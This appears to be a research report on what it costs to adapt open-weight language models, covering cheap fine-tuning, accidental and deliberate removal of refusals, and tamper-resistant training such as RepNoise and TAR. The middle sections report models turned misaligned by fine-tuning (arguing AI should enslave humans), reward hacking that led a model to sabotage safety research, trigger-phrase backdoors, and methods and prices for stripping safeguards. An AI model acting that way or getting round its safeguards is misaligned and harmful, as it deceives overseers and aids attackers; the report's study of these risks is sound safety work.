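Their accounts also show that the actual cost can be far higher than the formula's estimate. Pretraining the two Tamil models should take about 960 H100-hours, or $2,600, but the project used $10,100 in compute credits and $3,800 of the team's own money. That total includes some spending on fine-tuning, data and AI assistants. The team also spent about three weeks on failed training attempts, and had to repeat 4,221 steps when a machine shut down before they had copied the final weights. For a first attempt at a large run, five times the calculated compute cost is a reasonable budget.

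### Fields, skills and dispositions

Teaching a model a skill can cost less than teaching it a language. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s (about seven GPU-hours) and cost an estimated $19. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 56.7%. Part of that gain came from a change at answering time, when the program made the model keep reasoning if it started to finish early.

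The team chose the 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000, filtering for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours and produced a model about as good as the one trained on 1,000. Most of the effort therefore went into choosing the data, which is not included in the $19.

Reinforcement learning can be cheap too if the model is small. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) applied it with LoRA to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Their best version scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, and they put the cost of training and testing it at $9.

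Professional work usually lacks an answer key, so the main expense is expert judgement. The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out the financial documents its investors would find useful. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* explains that a prompt was not enough because experts can put only part of their judgement into words. Bridgewater's investors labelled documents instead. According to ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Financial Document Filtering with Expert Judgment*, the two companies then trained Qwen3-235B on those labels with reinforcement learning and distillation. Bridgewater is a customer of Tinker, which trains only with LoRA.

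Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* reports that the finished model averaged 84.7% accuracy over six tasks, against 78.2% for GPT 5.5, the best general model tested. It made 29.8% fewer errors and cost 13.8 times less to run. The general models already had plenty of financial knowledge, but according to PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT*, they lacked Bridgewater's private standard for what counts as a useful document. Public text would not have supplied that standard. To copy the result, an outsider could rent the same hardware but would still have to obtain the labels.

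Fine-tuning can also reverse behavior that the original developer trained into a model. DeepSeek-R1 avoided subjects that are politically sensitive in China or answered with official positions. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version trained to answer questions on these subjects. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 censored topics, and the team used a classifier to find 40,000 relevant prompts, then trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages and reports that the model kept its ability in mathematics and reasoning.

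If those 40,000 examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one full training pass would take about 12 H100-hours of arithmetic, or $34. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the run would need more than 9 terabytes of memory. For a company with a cluster, finding the topics and writing accurate answers cost more than the training.

In the table, a tilde marks an estimate and a dash marks a missing figure. Dates are for publication or release, except for the Tajik model, which the laboratory trained in 2025 and tested in 2026.

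| Date | Adaptation | Data | Compute | Price | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | LLaMA 7B to Chinese (Plus version) | 120 GB of text | ~450 H100-hours | ~$1,200 | Half as many tokens per text | — |
| Apr 2024 | Llama 2 7B to Japanese (Swallow) | 100B tokens | ~2,900 H100-hours | ~$8,000 | Japanese +7.4 | English −5.0 |
| Apr 2024 | Llama 2 70B to Japanese (Swallow) | 100B tokens | ~29,000 H100-hours | ~$80,000 | Japanese +7.0 | English −2.3 |
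| Early 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B to long reasoning (s1) | 1,000 examples | 7 H100-hours | ~$19 | AIME 26.7 to 56.7 | — |
| Feb 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 to open political answers (R1 1776) | 40,000 prompts | ~12 H100-hours | ~$34 | Answers on about 300 topics | Little in maths or reasoning |
| Feb 2025 | Typhoon 2 70B to reasoning (merge) | 19,000 examples | 60 H100-hours | $120 | AIME 10.0 to 46.6 | Thai accuracy 98.8 to 87.6 |
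| Summer 2025 | Qwen3-8B to Tajik (continued pretraining) | 375M tokens, four passes | ~33 H100-hours | ~$91 | Comprehension +9.9 | English −0.3, within noise |
| Jan 2026 | Granite 4 Micro to 54 languages (Kakugo) | 23M–77M tokens each | ~1 H100-hour at most | Under $50 each | Comprehension +9.9 | — |
| Jan 2026 | ThaiLLM-8B to Thai assistant (Typhoon-S) | 340,000 examples | 384 H100-hours | ~$1,050 | Thai average +4.5 over Qwen3-8B | English maths −9.6 |
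| Jun 2026 | Qwen3-235B to document filtering (Bridgewater) | Expert labels | — | — | 84.7%, against 78.2% for GPT 5.5 | — |
| Oct 2026 | Gemma 4 E4B to Tamil chat | 144,076 conversations | One desktop machine | — | Usable replies 23 to 34 of 50 | Translation into Tamil −9.1 |

The rows come from different tests and starting models, so their costs are not directly comparable. They show that a few hundred dollars of compute is now enough for many useful changes, and that the cheapest changes depend on earlier, more expensive training that someone else released.

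### Drawing out an ability or teaching one

Training can draw out knowledge or skills that a model already has but seldom uses, or it can teach the model ones it lacks. The s1 result looks like the first case, because a model learning mathematics from scratch should have gained much more from 59,000 problems than from 1,000.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to reward models for reasoning in Japanese. Within a few hundred steps, a model that had undergone continued pretraining in Japanese was reasoning in Japanese every time. A model without that pretraining was still reasoning in English after about 15,000 steps, because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model sometimes does, and this one never spontaneously reasoned in Japanese.

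Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai ran into the same limit with Thai law. Earlier research had suggested that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens knowledge a model already has, so they mixed in some ordinary text prediction. Their training objective is

L = L(reinforcement) + λ × b × L(text)

L(text) measures how badly the model predicts passages from relevant documents, and λ sets its weight. At each step, b is 1 with a chosen probability and 0 otherwise, so the model switches between practising the task and studying the documents. The method improved the model's Thai legal reasoning after about a day of training on four GPUs.

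Training on more conversations may not make up for a weak base model. Kumaresan and colleagues tripled the conversation data for their first Tamil model, from about 5,000 to 15,000 examples, but its best version still gave usable replies to only 8 of 100 prompts, so they decided to pretrain a new model.

An estimator can often find out which case applies before paying for any training. One cheap test is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. With such examples, Kumaresan and colleagues' final model solved 11 of 12 arithmetic problems instead of 3, but it did no better on logic or ordering problems. Multiple-choice questions can also reveal knowledge that a model doesn't show in conversation. An earlier version of the model gave wrong answers in conversation to 14 questions that its base model got right in multiple-choice form, and the chat model also got 10 of them right in that form.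 Fine-tuning has a good chance of fixing such failures cheaply. If the model fails every version of the test, the budget should allow for much more data.

There is no sharp line between drawing out what a model already knows and teaching it something new. Qwen3-8B already answered more than half the Tajik comprehension questions correctly before its continued pretraining, which helps explain why $91 of compute achieved so much. For safeguards, removing a refusal draws out knowledge the model already has, while undoing data filtering may require teaching it what was filtered out.

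### How harmless training weakens safeguards

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured the accidental loss of safeguards. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests the model complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning on another common dataset had similar effects.

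Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakened safeguards less than fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by members of the same team. Ordinary data probably weakens safeguards because it consists almost entirely of requests that the assistant fulfils, so the model has few refusals to imitate and becomes readier to answer everything.

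*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including arguments that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Among open-weight models, the effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though much weaker than in GPT-4o.

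To check whether bad code alone was responsible, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That copy stayed well behaved. The misalignment seems to have come more from the apparent intention behind the answers than from the code itself. The misaligned models also still refused many openly harmful requests, so a test that only counts refusals could miss the problem. In one variant, the hostile answers appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

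Later work made the effect easier to produce and study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause it in a larger one. Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases in an extended version of their study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, with newer models more affected.

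Few people adapting a model would knowingly train it on bad medical advice, but a carelessly collected dataset could contain some. Reinforcement learning can cause similar trouble when a model finds ways to cheat on its tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding exercises also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the cheating continued. This remedy, called inoculation prompting, fits the result with the security class, because in both cases the same behaviour spread less when the training context made it legitimate.

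Repairing the damage can also take little data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored good behaviour with further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. For the more common loss of refusals, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that safety examples making up about 3% of the training data substantially reduced harmful answers. With too many safety examples, the models began refusing harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

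Adding a few such examples does not guarantee that an adapted model will refuse harmful requests. Kumaresan and colleagues gave one version of their Tamil model 47 examples of refusing to help someone switch off security logs to take files from an office laptop, and it still agreed to help. They noticed this by reading the model's answers, and they say they did no systematic safety testing. Saidzoda and colleagues tested their Tajik models for comprehension, English knowledge and text prediction, none of which would show whether the models had stopped refusing harmful requests. The maker of an open-weight model cannot require the people who adapt it to add safety examples or test for safety. The maker's safety results therefore describe the model as released, and may not hold for adapted copies even when nobody has tried to weaken their safeguards.

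## What it costs to remove trained-in refusals

Deliberately removing a model's refusals takes far less data than teaching it a language. Published costs range from less than 20 cents to about $4,400, and the highest figure is one of the most recent. Model size explains only part of that range. The studies also differ in what they counted as a cost and how carefully they checked that the model still worked.

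### Published removal costs, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Ten examples also overrode many of the safeguards in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported cutting Llama 2-Chat 70B's refusal rate to about 1% on one GPU for less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*).

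By July 2024, the price had fallen to a few dollars or less. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed refusals from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than $0.50, and from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model.

In 2025, Perplexity trained its R1 1776 model to stop evading political questions, using an estimated $34 of computation. This is that year's closest equivalent to removing refusals of dangerous requests.

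The most detailed figure for a recent large model comes from Anthropic, which removed the refusals of GLM-5.3, a model Zhipu launched in August 2026. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that this took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. The model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and 2% to 12% afterwards. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

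Other institutions have tested whether safeguards can be removed but have not published the cost. Researchers led by Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI modified all 21 open-weight models they tested to bypass their safeguards, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, found GLM-5.3's predecessor potentially harder to manipulate with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that anyone hosting an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards regardless. Resistance to hostile prompts is therefore a poor guide to the cost of removing safeguards.

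| Published | Model | Cost | Refusals afterwards | Abilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023, Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Under $0.20 | Answered nearly any harmful request | — |
| Oct 2023, Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200 | About 1% | Kept on two benchmarks |
| Jul 2024, Volkov | Llama 3 8B | Under $0.50 | Attempted at least 86% of requests in every category but copyright | Maths −8.3 points |
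| Jul 2024, Volkov | Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50 | Attempted at least 90% in every category but copyright | Maths −4.6 points |
| Sep 2026, Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | About $4,400 | 2% to 12% | No drop on science questions |
| Sep 2026, Anthropic's estimate | GLM-5.3, experienced team | About $1,200 | — | — |

### What the series compares

According to Volkov, the GPU time needed to remove safeguards fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. These figures rest on very different kinds of evidence. The 2024 figure is a measurement, while the 2023 figure comes from private communication about an earlier project with Llama 2 13B.

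The 2022 point is an estimate of the time needed to turn Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA into an assistant, not to remove refusals from a model. Volkov scaled up the 24 GPU-hours that Stanford researchers had spent turning LLaMA-7B into an assistant called Alpaca, which gives about 220 GPU-hours. Meta released LLaMA and Stanford released Alpaca in 2023, not 2022.

Volkov chose models with similar scores on a general-knowledge test, so the series tracks the cost of getting an unrestricted model of fixed ability. That is a reasonable measure, but much of the fall comes from models getting smaller. GPU time fell from 220 hours for a 65-billion-parameter model to five minutes for an 8-billion-parameter one, a factor of about 2,700. Between the two models of nearly equal size, it fell from 24 hours to five minutes, a factor of 288. Alpaca's training set was also larger, with 52,000 examples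 compared with Volkov's 5,000 or 18,000.

The 4ND formula gives a training time similar to Volkov's. At the A100 speed used earlier, training an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 5,000 examples of 400 tokens would take about nine minutes, compared with five for Volkov's run. Removing refusals from a small model seems to cost about as much as any other small fine-tuning run, and it has become cheaper for the same reasons.

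The cost for GLM-5.3 doesn't fit the downward trend. Its predecessor has 753 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as Llama 3 70B, yet even the lower estimate for GLM-5.3 is about 480 times the cost of Volkov's 70B run. The computation for a single run cannot explain the gap, since the worked example for Inkling, another very large model, needed less than one H100-hour for 8 million tokens. Most of Anthropic's 2,200 hours were presumably spent finding settings that removed refusals without damaging the model, and testing the results. An experienced team could skip much of that search, which would explain why Anthropic expects such a team to need 73% less time.

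The GLM-5.3 figures are also based on $2 per GPU-hour. At the October price of $2.74 for an H100, the totals would be about $6,000 and $1,600. Neither includes wages, and one engineer's 40-hour week at $100 an hour would add $4,000. An estimate should therefore start in the thousands of dollars for a new and very large model, but can start below a dollar for a familiar 8-billion-parameter model.

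Attackers may not have to change the weights at all. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, with the lowest rate coming from a misleading prompt alone. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and keeps its own weights private, so they have a commercial interest in their comparison with Claude. But their measurements agree with CAISI's more general conclusion about open weights.

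### Why a few examples are enough

Developers may use thousands or millions of examples to train a model to behave safely, and Qi and colleagues undid most of the effect of that training with at most 100. Researchers have offered several explanations for why removing safe behavior takes so much less data than training it in.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

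If refusing is a matter of style, a few examples should be enough to replace it with another style. The evidence from removal fits this well, since the ten examples did not cover most of the harmful requests that the fine-tuned models went on to answer. Stanford HAI's brief concludes that such training reveals existing behaviour rather than adding new behaviour. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version one token at a time. Both versions ranked the same token first in about 78% of positions, and most of the differences were in stylistic words and safety disclaimers.

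The superficial alignment hypothesis is too strong as a general account of post-training. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that scores on mathematics, coding and reasoning kept rising as they added fine-tuning examples, and that models could learn new facts during fine-tuning. Moonshot's post-training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which more than doubled its score on exploiting software flaws, is also hard to describe as a change of style. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about refusals alone.

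Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained models with their base models on harmful requests and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the answer. Even a base model, which has no safety training, mostly went on to refuse once its answer opened with a few words of refusal. Similarly, a model that has started to comply usually continues. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the opening tokens most, so it acts on the same part of the answer that safety training shaped.

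This pattern persists in newer models. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 complied in 92% of Anthropic's simulated tests when the start of its reasoning was already compliant.

Evidence also suggests that refusal involves more than the opening words of a response. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models and traced refusal to one pattern in their internal activations. The pattern appears as the model processes the request, before it writes anything. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found several independent patterns that can each produce refusals.

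Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness by training a model to return to refusing partway through a harmful answer. The model resisted hostile prompts better but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, which suggests that the shallow opening is only part of the problem.

The third account concerns the balance between pretraining data and safety data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a model as a compressor of everything it has trained on. Their theory predicts that further training on a small new dataset disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

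change in fit to safety data ≈ k × change in fit to pretraining data

k = size of pretraining data ÷ size of safety data

The formula compares the sizes of the two changes and ignores their direction. For example, with 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and 150 million tokens of safety data, k is 100,000. A small amount of new training would disturb the refusals 100,000 times as much as the knowledge learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues call the resulting tendency to drift back towards pretraining "elasticity".

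Their experiments support the direction of this prediction. Models trained on more safe examples lost their good behaviour faster at first when the researchers then trained them on unsafe ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the theory assumes an idealized compressor, so a ratio such as 100,000 has not been measured.

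Some results also don't fit well with the theory that fine-tuned models drift back toward their pretrained behaviour. Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused most harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data, so it was far from fully returning to that behaviour. Emergent misalignment is even harder to explain this way, because the misaligned models can argue for enslaving humans, which pretrained models don't usually do.

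Where a developer should spend effort depends on which account is right. If refusals are only a thin layer of style, adding more of the usual kind would do little good, and the developer would do better to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Elasticity implies that safety material must make up a much larger share of all training, probably starting in pretraining. The finding about opening tokens is the most encouraging because it suggests a cheap change to post-training, but so far that change has helped mainly against prompt-based attacks.

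### One removal serves everyone

The published prices are what the first person pays to remove a model's refusals. Volkov notes that the result can be a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model. Split among 1,000 users, a $4,400 removal would cost $4.40 each, but in practice the users pay nothing.

Modified versions also appear quickly. A high-quality modified version of Llama 3 70B appeared 20 days after Meta released the original. Zhipu says it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after launch to finish safety evaluation and hardening, but Vonk reports that modified versions were online within days of the weights' release.

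A researcher or hobbyist who intends no harm can pay for a removal whose cost would have deterred a criminal. The developer of one removal tool says that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型*, a 2026 article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Alan Woodward, a security expert, considers the free release of such models risky but agrees that they help defenders investigate vulnerabilities.

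蕃新聞 also cites a November 2026 report by the publication *Transformer* that Hugging Face carried more than 6,500 models labeled as free of refusals or censorship in July. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that models modified by one popular method numbered more than 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

These counts depend heavily on the search terms. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had already examined 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models, more than *Transformer* counted ten months later. Different repositories often hold the same modified model in different compressed formats, so there are fewer separate removals than repositories. Modified models are also a small minority of the models built from open weights, given how many derivatives Qwen alone has. The counts indicate how easy it is to find a modified model,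 but they don't measure how many people use one or what for.

Hugging Face bans models made to damage systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The creator's other modified models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

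Unlike the first person to remove a model's refusals, later users have to choose among thousands of copies based on claims such as the 7.5% figure, which usually come from the copy's maker. Someone who needs a capable model would have to test several copies, but that takes far less skill than removing the refusals.

### What modified models agree to do

In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorists' use of technology, piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a test of how readily models help with terrorism. The organization graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests across 26 types of misuse. Two of the models were copies that anyone could download from well-known sites. Third parties had removed their refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

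The unmodified models did not refuse reliably. Across the whole sample, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a warning or refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of responses gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would return. Compliance rose from 17% when the person asking stated a harmful purpose to 42% when they claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content of the request stayed the same.

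Removing refusals adds least when users could already easily get the original model to comply. The pilot probably makes the original models look safer than they are in use, because each request was a single question with no follow-up or second attempt. It also included only two modified models, too few to tell how typical their compliance rates of 89% and 100% are. Compliance doesn't measure competence, so a model can comply with every request and still give wrong answers.

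### Damage, size and hardware

Removing refusals can make a model less capable. All three of Volkov's methods lowered Llama 3 8B's score on math word problems, from 76.0% to between 67.6% and 71.4%, and two of the three also lowered the 70B model's score. General knowledge scores barely changed. Volkov describes the overall loss as minimal, and some of the drop may be chance because the tests used small samples of questions. Still, a model that answers more harmful requests but reasons worse is only a partial success for whoever modified it. Volkov's main measure doesn't capture this loss because it counts any attempt to answer, even a useless one.

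Fafuła (2026) studied several model families and reports that removing refusals had side effects on how the models make decisions. Anthropic saw no drop in performance on science questions after modifying GLM-5.3, but such short questions may miss damage that would show up in a long task.

Refusals are harder to remove from very large models because the outcome is less certain, each failed attempt ties up expensive hardware, and few people have done it before. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) shows that it is still possible with a trillion parameters, in experiments on Kimi K2. Kimi K3 is nearly three times that size.

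Each user also has to pay separately to run the modified model. If GLM-5.3 is as large as its predecessor, its weights take up 753 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That requires at least three B300s, which cost about $33 an hour at the late November price. Running the model is therefore affordable but inconvenient for someone who only wants a few answers.

Smaller models lower this barrier. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working chain of exploits with 20 minutes of human attention. The work took eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. A company in a permissive country could remove the barrier altogether by running a large modified model and selling access to it, since its customers would need only an account.

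## How tamper-resistant training works

Refusals are cheap to remove because ordinary safety training leaves a model as easy to train as it was before. Tamper-resistant training aims to prepare the model before release so that later fine-tuning on harmful data will fail or cost far more.

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a developer can try to prevent either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) sorts fifteen published methods by which of the two they try to prevent. Twelve aim for anchoring, which keeps the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three aim for self-destruction, in which the attacker can still train the model to comply, but doing so ruins its general ability.

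All fifteen build on a loss, a number that measures how badly a model does at something and that training tries to lower. Zloczower and colleagues write the ordinary starting point as

L_align(θ) = L_safety(θ) + L_capability(θ)

θ stands for all the model's weights. The safety term is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the capability term is low when it handles harmless ones well. Each method changes this loss to represent a future attacker, and the changes follow four templates.

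### Stability under small changes

One template trains the model to keep refusing even when something disturbs it slightly:

loss = worst case over δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ × L_capability(θ)

The disturbance δ can be anything up to a fixed size, and λ sets how much general ability counts. Each training step finds the disturbance that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. Harmful fine-tuning also changes a model a little at a time, so refusals that survive every small disturbance should survive at least the start of an attack.

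Six of the fifteen methods use this template. Vaccine (2024) disturbs the model's internal activations at every layer, because harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations that refusals depend on. Others disturb only some layers, or the weights themselves.

The weakness is that a real attacker can exceed the chosen size. In tests by the developers of a rival method, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 harmful examples at a low learning rate raised its harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.47 without Vaccine and 0.28 with it. With 10,000 examples, the scores were 0.74 without Vaccine and 0.73 with it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across methods of this type, which protect less as the share of harmful data rises.

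### Removing harmful information

The rival method is RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed for cases where the developer has no control after release. Its template is

loss = L_align(θ) − β × L_harmful(θ) + α × R(θ)

L_harmful measures how badly the model predicts harmful answers. The minus sign means training makes those predictions worse. R is low when the activations that harmful text produces carry little usable information. α and β set the balance between the terms.

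The R term is needed because a model can be bad at predicting harmful answers and still hold the information behind them. Rosati and colleagues found that training on the other terms alone mostly changed the last layers, so an attacker could still use what the earlier layers held. RepNoise therefore pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise at each layer. If every harmful text produces much the same noise, later layers receive no useful information about the text.

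To test RepNoise, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, then used a classifier to score how harmful its answers were. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77. Extra refusal training gave no protection. The defence failed completely when the researchers froze roughly the first third of the layers while applying RepNoise, which supports their view that it has to change many of the model's layers.

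RepNoise lowered no benchmark score by more than two points, and the model still learned harmless tasks as well as the original did. But the defence depends on the developer having data similar to the attacker's. It resisted attacks that used types of harm left out of its training, as long as the examples came from the same dataset. Attacks using a different set of harmful questions could break it, as could stronger attacks with carefully chosen settings. Its designers think developers are unlikely to have data that closely matches an attacker's.

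### Simulating the attack

A developer can also rehearse the attack during training:

loss = L_align(θ) + λ × R(θ′), where θ′ = the weights after a simulated attack on θ

R penalizes behavior the developer does not want in the attacked model. The formula produces a form of anchoring if R is high when that model complies with harmful requests, and self-destruction if R is high when the model is still useful. CTRAP produces self-destruction by training the model to output a fixed error token after one simulated harmful step.

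Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is an anchoring method that simulates much longer attacks during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it mainly to suppress weapons-related knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first applied a simpler safeguard that steers the activations for each token of dangerous text towards a fixed random vector. By itself, this safeguard cut the model's accuracy on biology questions to 27.3%, but attacks brought accuracy back to 61.6% on average.

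The main stage then repeats one loop 750 times. The program starts from the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps, usually on dangerous text, as an attacker would. At regular points along the way, it measures how well the model is resisting, using text that the simulated attacker has not trained on. It then returns to the weights from before the attack and updates them so that the next attack will achieve less. The full objective is to minimize

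λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

An exact update would have to trace how each original weight influenced all 64 attack steps, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so attack(θ) = θ + shift. It can then apply the correction calculated for the attacked weights directly to the original ones.

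The choice of L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that the error rose sharply in the first few attack steps and then fell as the attack continued. They instead maximized entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next tokens. Llama 3 has 128,256 possible tokens, so entropy cannot exceed the natural logarithm of that number, about 11.76. With this loss, resistance eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack.

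The capability term keeps the rest of the model intact:

L_retain(θ) = L_text(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

L_text, one part of the retention loss, measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The other part is the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations at the start of this stage, when its weights were θ₀. For biology, the researchers gave resistance four times the weight of retention.

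They then attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24 ways each, with 500 training steps per attack. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated subjects before any attack.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best other method after attacks | Unrelated subjects, undefended to TAR |
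|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% to 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% to 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% to 60.7% |

Biology accuracy varied widely around the average. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left it at 30% or less, but six restored it to between 52% and 68%. Those six included both attacks that used LoRA, one of which brought accuracy within three points of the undefended model's. All of TAR's simulated attacks had updated every weight, so its training had not covered LoRA, the cheaper method. The researchers argue that developers can patch such gaps. Adding one more kind of simulated attack lowered accuracy after two related real attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, but developers can only patch the gaps found before release.

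Resistance also weakened as attacks ran longer. The 2025 version of the paper corrects two faults in the original release, one of which had made the test attacks too similar to the rehearsed ones. After the correction, resistance held for 500 steps in nearly all attacks, but by 1,000 steps it depended on the order of the attacker's data. Lengthening the rehearsed attacks from 8 steps up to 64 made resistance last longer, so a developer can gain some durability by using more compute.

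TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, hostile prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, averaged over five attacks, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model. Before tampering, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. A developer who used this version would make the released model easier to misuse by prompting, in return for a modest gain against fine-tuning.

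### What TAR costs the developer

The biggest drawback is a loss of general ability. Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by 10.6 points on average, which matters a lot to a developer whose model has to compete with others. Giving resistance and retention equal weight brought the biology model's accuracy on those subjects back up to 62.5%, but attacks then restored its accuracy on dangerous biology to 39.9% instead of 35.2%.

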